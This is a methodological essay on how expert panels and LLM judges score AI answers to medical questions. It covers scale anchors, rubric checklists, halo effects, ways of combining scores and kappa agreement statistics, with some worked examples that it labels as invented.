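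The numbers on a scale can change how people read its labels. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, in *Rating Scales*, asked German adults to rate their success in life on 11 points, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points ran from 0 to 10, 34% of people chose 5 or lower. When they ran from −5 to 5, 13% chose 0 or lower, which is the same part of the scale. People probably took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of success when it was labelled 0, but outright failure when it was labelled −5.

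Giving each score an adjective defines the middle of the scale, but one doctor's "good" may be another's "fair". Scores defined by consequences are easier to judge because doctors know what happens to patients, but they still need careful wording. In *HealMed*, the top score for harm covers answers with a "very low likelihood of harm", and the bottom score covers answers that could lead to death. Advice to take penicillin that doesn't mention allergies could fit both, because it would harm few patients but could kill one with a severe allergy. Defining scores by features of the answer is better still, since raters can point to those features in the text.

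### Anchors made from examples

Personnel psychologists worked on the same problem decades earlier. In 1963, Patricia Cain Smith and Lorne Kendall published a method for building scales whose anchors are examples of behaviour. Psychologists now call these behaviourally anchored rating scales. Babbitt and Nystrom (1989), in *Questionnaire Construction Manual Annex*, a review for the US Army, describe the usual procedure:

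1. People who know the job describe specific examples of good and bad performance, often hundreds of them.
2. A group of judges sorts the examples by the quality they illustrate. Researchers drop an example if too few judges put it under the same quality. The required share is usually between 60% and 80%.
3. Another group scores how good or bad each remaining example is.
4. The average of these scores determines where the example goes on the scale. If the scores vary widely, the example makes a poor anchor.

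CMB-Clin defines its lowest score for clinical proficiency as "no medical terminology". That anchor might well have failed the sorting step, because many judges would have put it under style.

Babbitt and Nystrom reproduce a nine-point scale for effort in army units, one of eight scales that researchers built from 1,163 examples of high and low morale. The example for a score of 9 is mechanics who find their own assembly mistake and ask for the hangar to open at the weekend so they can still deliver on Monday. At 5, soldiers do their jobs and keep busy but don't push for top performance. At 1, they deliberately slow down and make costly mistakes. Few units have done exactly these things, so the rater has to judge which example is closest to what she has seen.

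Babbitt and Nystrom found no consistent evidence that behaviorally anchored rating scales beat simpler ones, and they warn that the scales take time and money to build. But in *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017) link the scales to higher reliability and less bias in structured job interviews. The scales may work well there because every candidate answers the same questions, so the examples on the scale closely match what the rater hears.

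The examples may work less well in a new setting. Borman and Vallon (1974) had supervisors at two hospitals rate nurses on a Smith and Kendall scale developed elsewhere and on a plain numerical scale. With the Smith and Kendall scale, the supervisors agreed slightly more, but they were more lenient and distinguished less well between nurses. Borman and Vallon suggest that some examples didn't fit these hospitals, and that it may have mattered that the supervisors hadn't helped build the scale.

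Sample answers to medical questions have the same limitation. Answer C shows clearly what a 2 means for the short bowel case, but it is little help to a doctor scoring advice about asthma. A panel that covers many specialties would need samples from several of them.

### Scales that fit any question

Most benchmarks instead describe features of the answer in words that fit any question, as *HealMed* does for completeness. *LLMEval-Med* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese benchmark of 2,996 medical questions, combines general levels with a checklist for each question. Medical experts list core requirements, which contain the essential information, and secondary requirements. The table paraphrases *HealMed*'s completeness scale and the *LLMEval-Med* scale for medical knowledge. Both scales come from prompts for LLM judges, though *HealMed*'s experts also scored completeness from 1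 to 5.

| Score | *HealMed*, completeness | *LLMEval-Med*, medical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All essential information; may omit reference details that the question does not require | Meets core and secondary requirements; no safety risk |
| 4 | Main information present; omissions don't meaningfully affect usefulness, interpretation or safety | Meets core but not secondary requirements; minor errors; no safety risk |
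| 3 | Partly correct, but omits some useful information | Important errors, so core requirements not fully met; no safety risk |
| 2 | Omits major clinical information, or is too vague to rely on | Key information conflicts with the reference, errors leave core requirements unmet, or there is an obvious safety risk |
| 1 | Misses the central point or does not answer | Key information conflicts with the reference, many errors leave core requirements completely unmet, or there is an obvious safety risk |

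Unlike CMB-Clin's scale, *HealMed*'s accounts for how much an omission matters. Under its instructions, the judge must also lower the score if an answer leaves out a safety-critical warning that the reference contains. The reply about itching in pregnancy could therefore get a 2 if the reference mentioned the liver disease. The scale's weakness is that it doesn't clearly separate a 4 from a 5, since both allow omissions that hardly matter.

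The checklist in *LLMEval-Med* makes the scale more specific, but an answer's score still depends on what the checklist's writers treat as core. Answer D includes intravenous nutrition and drugs but omits feeding through the gut. It comes closest to a 4 if gut feeding is secondary, but a 3 or lower fits better if gut feeding is core.

The lower levels also overlap. An answer must meet every condition for a 3, but any one condition is enough for a 2 or a 1. One condition for both a 2 and a 1 is that key information conflicts with the reference, so an answer that fits a 3 also fits both lower scores. A dangerous answer also fits both a 2 and a 1.

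The *LLMEval-Med* scale for medical reasoning has a gap between 3 and 4. An answer scores 4 if its conclusion is correct but its reasoning is incomplete or unclear, and 3 if its reasoning contains factual errors and its conclusion is wrong. An answer that reaches the right conclusion through a factual error doesn't properly fit either score.

Zhang and colleagues count an answer as usable if it scores 4 or more, and report the share of usable answers instead of an average. The best of the 13 models they tested in 2025, DeepSeek-R1, reached 64%. For tasks such as writing a medical record, human raters score safety as 0 or 1, and a 0 makes the whole answer unusable.

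### Yes-or-no items with points

OpenAI's HealthBench replaces rating levels with checklist items that physicians wrote. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each item has a criterion and a positive or negative number of points, and the grader decides only whether the answer meets the criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

Some items are generic, and others are written for a particular question. *Health-SCORE* (2026) gives an example of each. The generic item requires an answer to advise urgent care for warning symptoms, while the specific version requires it to tell a patient with chest pain or shortness of breath to go to the emergency department.

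*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench items to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. About 85% of the 41,180 items each concerned a single conversation, and the rest came from a shared set. About 30% of the items described content to avoid. Each summary had 2 to 48 items, with a median of 12.

The next table applies this method to the short bowel case. The items and points are invented for illustration.

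| Item | Points | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives nutrition through a vein | 8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Replaces lost salts | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a drug to slow the bowel | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a drug to reduce stomach acid | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starts gut feeding in small amounts and increases it | 6 | Yes | No | No |
| Considers surgery if the bowel does not adapt | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
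| Stops intravenous nutrition too early | −10 | No | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **25/25 (100%)** | **1/25 (4%)** | **17/25 (68%)** |

Each item should contain only one requirement. If the second item were "replaces lost fluids and salts", graders might disagree about whether Answer C, which mentions only salts, meets it. Physicians sometimes disagree even about simpler items.

The negative item lowers Answer C's score from 44% to 4%, but only because someone foresaw that mistake and wrote an item for it. Answer B would still score 100% if it recommended a hundred times the usual dose of the bowel-slowing drug, because no item covers the dose.

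Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested whether adding a medical error to an answer lowers its rubric score. They had a language model answer HealthBench questions, then had another model make a copy of each answer with one medical error added. An LLM judge graded each original and its faulty copy on the same rubric items. The most common result was a tie. The probability that the original scored higher, counting ties as half, was 0.60, compared with 0.50 by chance. On HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark with about two items per question instead of eleven, the probability was close to 0.50.

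Specific items detected the errors somewhat better than generic ones (0.61 against 0.54). Farrow and colleagues showed why in a separate test on 490 pairs of correct and false answers. They used highly specific items, most of which checked a particular fact, and then removed the fact-checking items. On the hardest pairs, the probability fell from 0.79 to 0.66, and the share of ties rose from 4% to 39%. This test was easier than real use because the model that wrote the items had information about the correct answers.

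Many of the errors the items missed were serious. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly about wrong doses and thresholds, such as an incorrect blood pressure target, yet the HealthBench items were among the worst at detecting these.

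All the graders were language models, so the results don't show how well doctors would do with the same items. A doctor would probably do better with a generic item such as "the advice is accurate", because she could use her own knowledge. But if the items don't mention doses and she notices a dangerous dose, she has nowhere to record it on a yes-or-no form. A checklist therefore also needs a general score for correctness or harm, or at least a space for other serious errors.

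More items would help only if they covered the right facts. In a pilot for *ClinConsensus* (2026), another Chinese benchmark, physicians tried different numbers of items per case. They missed core content when they used too few and spread the score over minor details when they used too many. Most cases needed 28 to 32 items, and the researchers settled on 30.

Some evidence suggests that specific items are also more reproducible. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), rankings based on items for each case were fairly consistent across repeated consultations, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.92. Broad ratings, such as those for clinical communication, varied more. The 0.92 is for the total of all the case items, and a total is usually more stable than a single item, so it overstates the advantage of any one item.

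### How many levels, and what to do with doubt

More levels let a rater record finer differences, but only if she can tell the levels apart. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, raters scored anaesthetists on a nine-point scale where 1 to 3 meant poor and 7 to 9 meant excellent, so each label covered three numbers. Babbitt and Nystrom describe an experiment in which people could mark their judgment anywhere on an unbroken line. Participants felt this made them more accurate, but they used the line as if it had only five or six categories.

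Three levels can be too few. In *Development of an empathy and clarity rating scale*, educators rating medical students found it hard to judge on three levels whether a student's skill was adequate for their stage of training, so the researchers switched to five. In CQA-Eval, a study of long clinical answers, researchers merged five levels into three. A good rule is to use no more levels than the researchers can describe without repeating themselves.

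Researchers also have to decide whether to include a neutral midpoint. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), specialists used five-point scales for most graded qualities, but they rated how comprehensive a list of possible diagnoses was on a four-point scale, which required them to lean one way. When the researchers put all the ratings on one chart, no point on the four-point scale matched the chart's middle category, "neither favorable nor unfavorable".

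A neutral 3 is hard to interpret because the rater may think the answer is mediocre, think it is good in some parts and bad in others, or not know. *HealMed*'s scale for agreement with clinical consensus has this problem, because a 3 covers answers whose support is "unclear". A surgeon who doesn't know the current evidence on an antidepressant might give a good answer a 3. The middle score doesn't need to be neutral if each level describes a definite amount of a quality, as in *HealMed*'s completeness scale.

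Raters who lack the knowledge to score an answer need a separate "cannot judge" option. The form for rating clinicians' interviews has a single option for "cannot rate", "does not apply" and "clinician did not perform this". If researchers leave these ratings out of the average, a clinician who never asks about a patient's medication avoids a low score for that omission. The form should list these as three options, and researchers should treat only the first two as missing data.

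### What a reference answer does to raters

A reference answer gives all raters the same expectations, so it should make their scores more consistent. Farrow and colleagues found a similar effect with LLM judges, where the gap between weaker and stronger models narrowed as the items included more of the facts. Doctors who know different amounts about a rare disease may benefit in the same way, although this study can't confirm it.

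But the reference can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues asked ten physicians to check samples from four medical datasets. The physicians judged 86% of the *LLMEval-Med* entries factually correct, compared with 70% to 78% in the others. Some of the entries they didn't judge correct may be matters of interpretation. If a reference is wrong and the raters follow it, they will mark down correct answers, and high agreement between them won't reveal the problem.

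A correct reference can also mislead raters, because it may be only one of several good answers. To prevent this, *HealMed* instructs the judge to use the reference as its main guide but not to penalise an answer for being shorter or for adding correct and relevant information. On the scale for agreement with the reference, an answer loses points only for content that contradicts the reference, misleads the reader or makes the answer less useful.

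Such instructions may not be enough. *HealMed* compares its LLM judge with medical experts on 45 answers in each of three languages. In Chinese and Japanese, the judge gave lower scores than the experts on every criterion, and the gap was widest for agreement with the reference (0.62 points in Chinese and 1.04 in Japanese). There was almost no gap in Thai. The judge may have followed the reference too closely, or the Chinese and Japanese experts may have been lenient.

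In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark based on Chinese online consultations, a language model drafts checklist items from the original doctor's reply. Physicians then point out missing items and other faults, and a second model revises the list until they approve it. The revisions change or remove items that are too specific to the original reply. If the doctor had recommended one of several suitable antibiotics, for example, the physicians could ask for an item that accepts any of them. This takes more work than showing raters the reply, but it settles in advance which alternatives are acceptable.

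### Rewriting the proficiency scale

The clinical proficiency scale in CMB-Clin mixes vocabulary, depth and correctness. A replacement could start with two scales, one for correctness and one for harm.

| Score | Correctness | Harm if a doctor follows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every statement and recommendation is correct | None expected |
| 4 | Every recommendation is correct, but a background statement is wrong | Harm that needs no treatment, such as brief discomfort |
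| 3 | Every main recommendation is correct, but a minor one is wrong | Harm that needs treatment but is neither life-threatening nor disabling |
| 2 | A main recommendation is wrong, but at least one other is correct | Life-threatening harm, with full recovery expected |
| 1 | No recommendation is correct | Death or permanent disability |

When scoring correctness, raters ignore vocabulary and omissions. Before the raters start, the researchers list the main recommendations for each question, which here are those on feeding through a vein and through the gut.

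For harm, raters choose the worst outcome they would expect in at least one in 100 similar patients. This separates severity from likelihood, which *HealMed*'s scale mixes. The threshold is arbitrary, and doctors can only estimate whether an outcome meets it. A study of a chatbot with millions of users would need a lower threshold, or a separate score for likelihood, because even rare harms would affect many people.

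| Answer | Proficiency on CMB-Clin's scale | Correctness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (correct, in plain words) | 1 or 5, depending on the anchor | 5 | 5 |
| C (technical, with a dangerous error) | 4 if the rater thinks the error is minor; otherwise no anchor fits | 2 | 2 |

Answer B no longer loses points for its plain language. Answer C gets a 2 for correctness because its feeding advice is wrong but its advice on drugs, salts and surgery is right. It gets a 2 for harm because the patient already has low potassium, and worse diarrhoea could lower it enough to disturb his heartbeat. Raters can still disagree about Answer C, but now they disagree about the risk to the patient rather than what the scores mean. For example, a rater who expects the hospital to notice the drop too late could choose a 1.

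### Trying the scale before the study

Even experienced doctors need practice with a new scale. *Integrating behavioral assessment in instructional design for competency-based medical education* recommends giving expert raters clear definitions, specific examples and a plan for unclear cases. Zhang and colleagues gave their experts a manual and an online training session. The experts then independently scored the same sample of answers and met to resolve differences and refine the guidelines.

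Suppose three doctors try the new scales on Answers A to E. Answer E describes the disease but recommends nothing. One doctor gives it a 5 for correctness because it contains no mistakes, and another gives it a 1 because it contains no correct recommendation. Both doctors have followed the scale's wording. The researchers could fix this by adding a "no recommendation to judge" option and scoring the missing treatment advice under completeness and harm instead.

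The doctors also disagree about the harm from Answer D. One gives it a 5 because the patient would be safe today, while another gives it a 2 because months of intravenous feeding could cause a serious bloodstream infection. The researchers therefore need to add a time limit, such as the next three days. They should also tell raters to assume the doctor does only what the answer mentions, because otherwise omissions will never count as harmful.

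Not every disagreement calls for new wording. A doctor who overlooked Answer C's instruction to stop intravenous nutrition needs to read more carefully. If two doctors noticed the instruction but disagree about how dangerous it is, a new anchor might only hide their disagreement.

A pilot can also improve the way raters work. The educators who tested the empathy and clarity scale found it more helpful to write down what a student had done and then choose a score, so the researchers changed the instructions to require this. If raters of medical answers first noted the most serious error or omission, the panel's discussion would also be quicker.

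Training alone may not be enough. In the studies that Babbitt and Nystrom reviewed, a training session of five or six minutes had little effect on the quality of ratings, and three hours of training did not make them more accurate. In another study, four hours of training did make ratings more accurate.

The pilot should include answers from the whole range of scores, or the lowest anchors will remain untested. Strong models now give few obviously dangerous answers, so researchers may have to create some, for example by adding one error to a good answer, as Farrow and colleagues did.

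The study itself needs answers the raters haven't already discussed. Raters may remember the scores they agreed on in the meeting, and the researchers have revised the anchors to fit those answers, so agreement on them will overstate how well raters agree on new ones. Zhang and colleagues revised their checklists after studying cases where GPT-4o and human raters disagreed, and report that the two agreed on whether an answer was usable about 92% of the time. If that figure includes the cases used for the revisions, agreement on new answers is probably lower.

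## Whether the four scores are separate, and how to combine them

A panel's four scores give fewer than four separate pieces of information about an answer if a single impression drives several of them. In the doctors' ratings for CMB-Clin, the models' average scores for completeness and clinical proficiency have a correlation of 0.998. Proficiency also has a correlation of 0.99 with relevance and 0.97 with fluency, even though the definitions of fluency and proficiency have little in common. Wang and colleagues don't report these correlations, but they can be calculated from the published averages.

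### The halo effect

In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike published a study in which army officers had rated their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings correlated more strongly than he thought the real qualities could. For three of the raters, scores for physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with scores for intelligence and 0.39 with scores for leadership. Thorndike concluded that an officer tended to see a man as generally good or generally poor and let that impression influence every rating, which psychologists call the halo effect. Because good qualities can really occur together, correlated ratings show a halo effect only if they correlate more strongly than the qualities do.

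A doctor could easily form such an impression from Answer C, which uses correct technical terms but gives dangerous feeding advice. We can reasonably guess that a person who writes fluent medical prose has medical training. That guess is much less reliable for a language model, which can write equally well whether its advice is right or wrong. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) also warns that people may believe a text because it is easy to read. The reverse can also happen, if a doctor notices the danger in Answer C and marks down its fluency.

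The layout of the rating form may make this more likely. In CMB-Clin, the buttons for all four criteria were in one row below the answer, starting with fluency, so each doctor gave the four scores within seconds of one another.

### Experiments that vary the style

To find out whether polished writing raises medical scores, researchers would need to write the same content in a polished and a clumsy version and show each clinician only one. Few studies, if any, seem to have done this with clinicians. The closest experiments used students, members of the public or crowdworkers.

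The best-known research on how delivery affects ratings began in 1973, when an actor gave an impressive but meaningless lecture as "Dr. Myron L. Fox". In a later experiment, whose abstract Discover reprinted, researchers varied the delivery and the content separately and asked 207 students to rate the lecture. Students gave higher ratings to lectures with more content when the delivery was dull, but not when it was engaging. If doctors react in the same way, their medical scores would be least informative for strong models, whose answers nearly all read well.

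The students did learn more from the engaging lectures, though, so their higher ratings were partly deserved. *Better Writing in Scientific Publications Builds Reader Confidence and Understanding* similarly reports that when scientific abstracts were written in the most accessible style, readers' understanding rose from 48% to 58% and their confidence from 44% to 58%. Clear writing may also help a doctor who is checking an answer find a dangerous sentence.

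*Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness* has the cleanest design. The researchers made four versions of each of nine short health texts: one without errors, one with misspellings, one with words in capitals and one with both. Each participant saw every text once, in one version. Misspellings and capitals each lowered trust, and their effects were additive. The participants were laypeople, and doctors who can check the content may rely less on such signs.

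An answer's tone can affect how raters judge its correctness. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking and colleagues had language models write more or less assertive answers. Crowdworkers trusted the assertive answers more and found fewer of the factual errors in them. In the least assertive answers, crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in ordinary answers, while expert annotators found fewer. The answers also differed somewhat in content, because the less assertive ones tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

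The evidence from clinicians is observational. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 choices from clinicians who asked their own questions and picked between two models' answers. An answer's chance of winning varied with its amount of bold text and number of lists, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' overall strength. Adjusting for style changed the models' ratings little, with a correlation of 0.96 between the ratings before and after, though the top model fell to third place. Style may therefore sway single judgments without much effect on a comparison of models. The study can't establish that style itself caused the choices, because an answer with more lists may also have better content.

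Some researchers try to remove differences in style before the doctors see the answers. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) rewrote answers from a cancer charity to look like a language model's, with a summary sentence before each paragraph and bullet points or numbered lists. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how much style would have affected the ratings.

### Halo or real differences

The correlations in CMB-Clin could arise without a halo effect, because the models ranged from GPT-4 to small systems that often failed to answer the question, and a weak model tends to be worse at everything. Similarly, height and vocabulary would correlate strongly in a group of children aged 3 to 15 because both increase with age.

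One fault can also rightly lower two scores. *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* (Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues, 2023), in which 33 physicians tested ChatGPT, includes a question about which oral antibiotics can treat MRSA, a resistant bacterial infection. ChatGPT listed some drugs that don't come in oral form and left out one of the most important that does. The physician fairly gave the answer 3 out of 6 for accuracy and 1 out of 3 for completeness.

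GPT-4, used as a judge, also scored eight of the models that the doctors rated. For these eight, fluency and proficiency correlate at 0.97 in the doctors' scores but only 0.69 in GPT-4's. DoctorGLM accounts for much of the difference. The doctors and GPT-4 both gave it 2.30 for proficiency, but GPT-4 rated its fluency a full point higher. The doctors may have rated its language lower because its medical content was poor, which would be a halo effect. Or GPT-4 may have missed faults in the Chinese, as LLM judges did in the Indian languages that Hamna and colleagues studied.

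The correlation of 0.998 between completeness and proficiency is harder to explain by differences between models alone. If an answer's proficiency score were typically one point away from what its completeness score would predict, most of these gaps would cancel out over about 29 answers per model, but a model's average would still be off by about 0.19. The actual averages are off by only about 0.05, which implies a typical gap of at most 0.3 points per answer, although the estimate is rough with 11 models. The doctors' average scores for completeness and proficiency must therefore have been close for most single answers. Answers that were complete but wrong, or correct but incomplete, were either rare or got similar scores on both criteria. The same calculation for fluency and proficiency allows gaps of more than a point, so those two scores may have differed a good deal on single answers.

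Other panels separated their criteria better. Goodman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.4 between accuracy and completeness for single answers. The correlation would probably be higher if completeness had been rated on more than three levels and if completely wrong answers had received a completeness score. In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, experts gave chatbots and urologists nearly the same average for accuracy (4.5 and 4.6) but very different averages for completeness (2.4 and 1.6 on a three-point scale). The chatbots also scored higher for tone but not for accuracy, although a small halo effect could have raised their accuracy scores and closed a gap that would otherwise have favoured the urologists.

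The largest set of clinicians' scores suggests that the criteria overlap. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) used ratings from more than 700 clinicians, who scored answers on several criteria and also chose the better of two. Answers that failed on accuracy or harmlessness also scored lower on the other criteria. Elhassan and colleagues take this as a sign that bad answers are bad in many ways, but a halo effect, in which one fault lowers a rater's other scores, would produce the same pattern.

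They also tested how well different features explain the clinicians' choices, on a measure of fit with a maximum of 1. Accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.55, while length, clarity and completeness reached 0.59. All the features together reached 0.73, far below the sum of those two figures, so the two groups must largely contain the same information. Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features, but that label doesn't suit completeness, since leaving out a warning can harm a patient.

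### How to tell them apart

The individual scores from CMB-Clin would help, because three doctors scored each answer. Suppose one doctor's completeness scores correlate at 0.9 with her own proficiency scores but at only 0.5 with another doctor's. If the doctors otherwise agree well about proficiency, the extra correlation comes from the doctor rather than the answers. This check would miss a halo effect that all three doctors share, for example if polished prose impresses all of them.

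Detecting a shared halo would require answers written for the purpose. Researchers could write clumsy versions of Answer A, which is correct, and Answer C, which is dangerous, adding grammar mistakes but keeping the advice the same. Each doctor would then score one of the four texts. If the clumsy version of Answer A gets a lower proficiency score than the polished one, the language has affected the medical score. If polish raises the proficiency score of Answer C more than that of Answer A, it also helps to hide the danger. If the polished Answer C gets a lower fluency score than the polished Answer A, the medical content has affected the language score. Answer B could not serve as the clumsy version of Answer A, because it is well written and differs from Answer A in vocabulary, which the CMB-Clin anchors reward.

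Until someone runs this experiment, a panel can lower the risk by scoring medical quality for all answers first and fluency in a separate round, or by having different raters score fluency.

### What the average does

Wang and colleagues rank the models by the plain average of the four scores. That treats every step on the scale as equal in size, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee. On the harm scale proposed earlier, 5 means no expected harm and 1 means death or permanent disability. If one model gets 5, 5, 5 and 1 on four answers and another gets 4, 4, 4 and 3, the first has the higher average, 4 against 3.75, although one of its answers could kill or permanently disable a patient. An ordinal scale fixes only the order of the levels, so the lowest level could just as well be −5 as 1. The first model's average would then be 2.5, and it would rank below the second.

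An average also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, so Answer C can do well despite its dangerous advice. The same thing affects the ranking at the bottom of the CMB-Clin table. The columns below that leave out fluency are averages of the other three scores.

| Model | Doctors, all four | Doctors, without fluency | GPT-4, all four | GPT-4, without fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
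| DoctorGLM | 2.71 | 2.37 | 2.67 | 1.98 |
| Bentsao | 2.70 | 2.43 | 2.55 | 2.11 |
| ChatGLM-Med | 2.26 | 2.04 | 2.38 | 1.98 |

DoctorGLM ranks above Bentsao only because it scores higher on fluency. Without fluency, Bentsao ranks higher in both the doctors' scores and GPT-4's, and DoctorGLM drops to a tie for last place in GPT-4's. The differences in the doctors' scores are too small to show which model is better, but counting fluency as a quarter of the result decided their order, and Wang and colleagues don't justify that weight.

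### Alternatives to the average

The simplest alternative is to report a separate result for each criterion, as Wang and colleagues do alongside the average. But averaging within each criterion still hides rare dangerous answers.

Reporting the share of answers below a safety threshold can reveal failures that an average hides. Elhassan and colleagues used a scale from −2 to +2, on which −1 means that an answer could mislead or leaves out something important, and they report the share of ratings at −1 or lower as the failure rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a medical version of Llama 3.3 had nearly the same average for harmlessness, 0.92 and 0.93, but failure rates of 7.2% and 14.8%. The clinicians rated the two models on different cases, so this doesn't prove that Gemini is safer. Failure rates also varied greatly by specialty. In reproductive health, 3.6% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness,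 while for heart tracings, which the models had to read from images, 89.9% did.

The drawback of failure shares is that they take many answers to estimate precisely. If none of a model's 29 answers in CMB-Clin had been dangerous, its true failure rate could still have been as high as about 10%. Researchers would need about 1,100 answers per model to have an 80% chance of telling a 2% failure rate from a 4% one.

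A stricter rule fails any answer that could cause serious harm, whatever its other scores. Zhang and colleagues apply such a rule to some tasks in *LLMEval-Med*. Answer C fails under this rule, despite its good prose. Researchers must then decide how many raters it takes to fail an answer. If three doctors each independently see serious harm in 5% of safe answers, and one vote is enough, the panel will fail about 14% of them. If the rule requires a majority, a dangerous answer will pass when only one doctor notices the danger. It is probably best to have another expert review any answer that even one doctor votes to fail.

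Elhassan and colleagues give safety priority in another way. Before ranking the models, they reversed a clinician's preference if the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy. That seems too blunt, because a tiny inaccuracy can then outweigh everything else, including a serious omission.

### Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression compares models without assuming equal steps. It treats each score as a sign of a hidden quality that can take any value. Four thresholds divide this quality into the five scores, and the data determine how far apart the thresholds lie. For each threshold *k* from 1 to 4:

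log (chance of a score above *k* ÷ chance of a score of *k* or below) = quality of the model + leniency of the rater − difficulty of the question − threshold *k*

The terms for the rater and the question keep an AI model from looking worse because a strict doctor rated it or it was given a hard case. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) uses a version with terms for each participant and each pair of articles. Mwaniki and colleagues used ordinal regression in their Kenyan study.

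The result is usually an odds ratio. Suppose half of one model's answers score 4 or 5 (odds of 1 to 1) and a fifth score 5 (odds of 1 to 4). If another model has twice the odds, an odds ratio of 2, then 67% of its answers will score 4 or 5 and 33% will score 5.

In its basic form, the method assumes that the ratio is the same at every threshold. This assumption fails when one model gives more perfect answers than another but also more dangerous ones, which is the case that matters most for safety. The method also handles only one criterion at a time, so it doesn't determine how to weigh fluency against harm. Researchers who use it should still report the share of dangerous answers.

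### The case for a single number

A hospital that has to choose one model will combine the criteria somehow, even if the researchers don't. If the researchers fix a formula before they see the results, they can't pick the criterion on which their favourite model did best. A single number can also be enough when the criteria agree. In CMB-Clin, ranking the models by clinical proficiency alone would change the overall ranking only by swapping ChatGPT and GPT-4 and tying DoctorGLM with Bentsao. But this also means that the other three scores added little to the ranking, and the doctors could have used that time to rate more answers.

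Another argument for averaging is that it reduces random error. If a doctor's four scores are each typically off by one point, and the errors are independent, the average is typically off by only half a point. A halo effect weakens this argument because it makes the errors similar. If the errors correlate at 0.8, the average is still off by about 0.9 points, so it is hardly more reliable than a single score.

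A single score for answers to medical questions is defensible if high ratings on other scales can't mask dangerous answers. Researchers could first report the share of each model's answers that could cause serious harm, and set a maximum. They could then rank the models within that limit by a weighted average of completeness, relevance and correctness, using weights that clinicians chose in advance. Fluency would count only as a yes-or-no check, so better prose couldn't raise a model above one that gave better medical answers.

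## Measuring agreement between raters

Researchers often don't report how well their raters agreed. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked at 14 studies in which experts rated medical answers. Only four reported any measure of agreement, and only one released the raters' individual judgments. For most of the others, as for CMB-Clin, readers can't tell how often the raters disagreed.

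Even when researchers report agreement, the figure depends heavily on the statistic they choose. For example, the same scores can have 90% raw agreement and a kappa below zero.

### Ten answers and two doctors

In this invented example, three doctors score ten answers for completeness from 1 to 5. The first calculations use only the scores from Doctors 1 and 2.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
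|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Doctor 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Doctor 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Percent agreement is the share of answers that get the same score from both doctors. Doctors 1 and 2 match on seven of the ten, so their agreement is 70%. The measure is easy to understand, but two doctors who scored at random would also match sometimes.

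Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) explains that a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance. Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if each doctor kept her own mix of scores but assigned them to answers at random. Doctor 1 gave a 5 to 30% of answers and Doctor 2 to 20%, so by chance both would give a 5 to the same answer 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time. The other four scores add 9%, 4%, 2% and 1%, for a total of 22%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.22) ÷ (1 − 0.22), or 0.62.

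Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious, whether the scores are 5 and 4 or 5 and 1. Quadratic-weighted kappa instead counts the square of the distance between the two scores, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

Doctors 1 and 2 differ by one point on three answers, which gives an average squared difference of 0.3. Pairing each of Doctor 1's scores with each of Doctor 2's gives 3.34, the average expected by chance. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.3 ÷ 3.34, or 0.91.

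Now suppose Doctor 2 swaps her scores for answers 3 and 8. Answer 3 gets a 5 from one doctor and a 2 from the other, perhaps because only one noticed a serious omission. Percent agreement stays at 70% and Cohen's kappa at 0.62, but weighted kappa falls to 0.67. Weighted kappa is usually the better choice for a five-point scale, although, like an average, it treats the steps as equal. A report of "kappa" that doesn't specify the weighting is hard to interpret because the two versions can differ so much.

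### Larger panels and missing scores

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters by counting the pairs of raters who agree. All three doctors gave answer 1 a 5, so all three pairs agree. For answer 2, only one of the three pairs agrees. Over the ten answers, an average of 67% of pairs agree. To estimate chance agreement, Fleiss' kappa pools all 30 scores, which include six 5s, ten 4s, seven 3s, five 2s and two 1s. Squaring each score's share and adding the results gives a chance agreement of 24%. Fleiss' kappa is then (0.667 − 0.238) ÷ (1 − 0.238), or 0.56.

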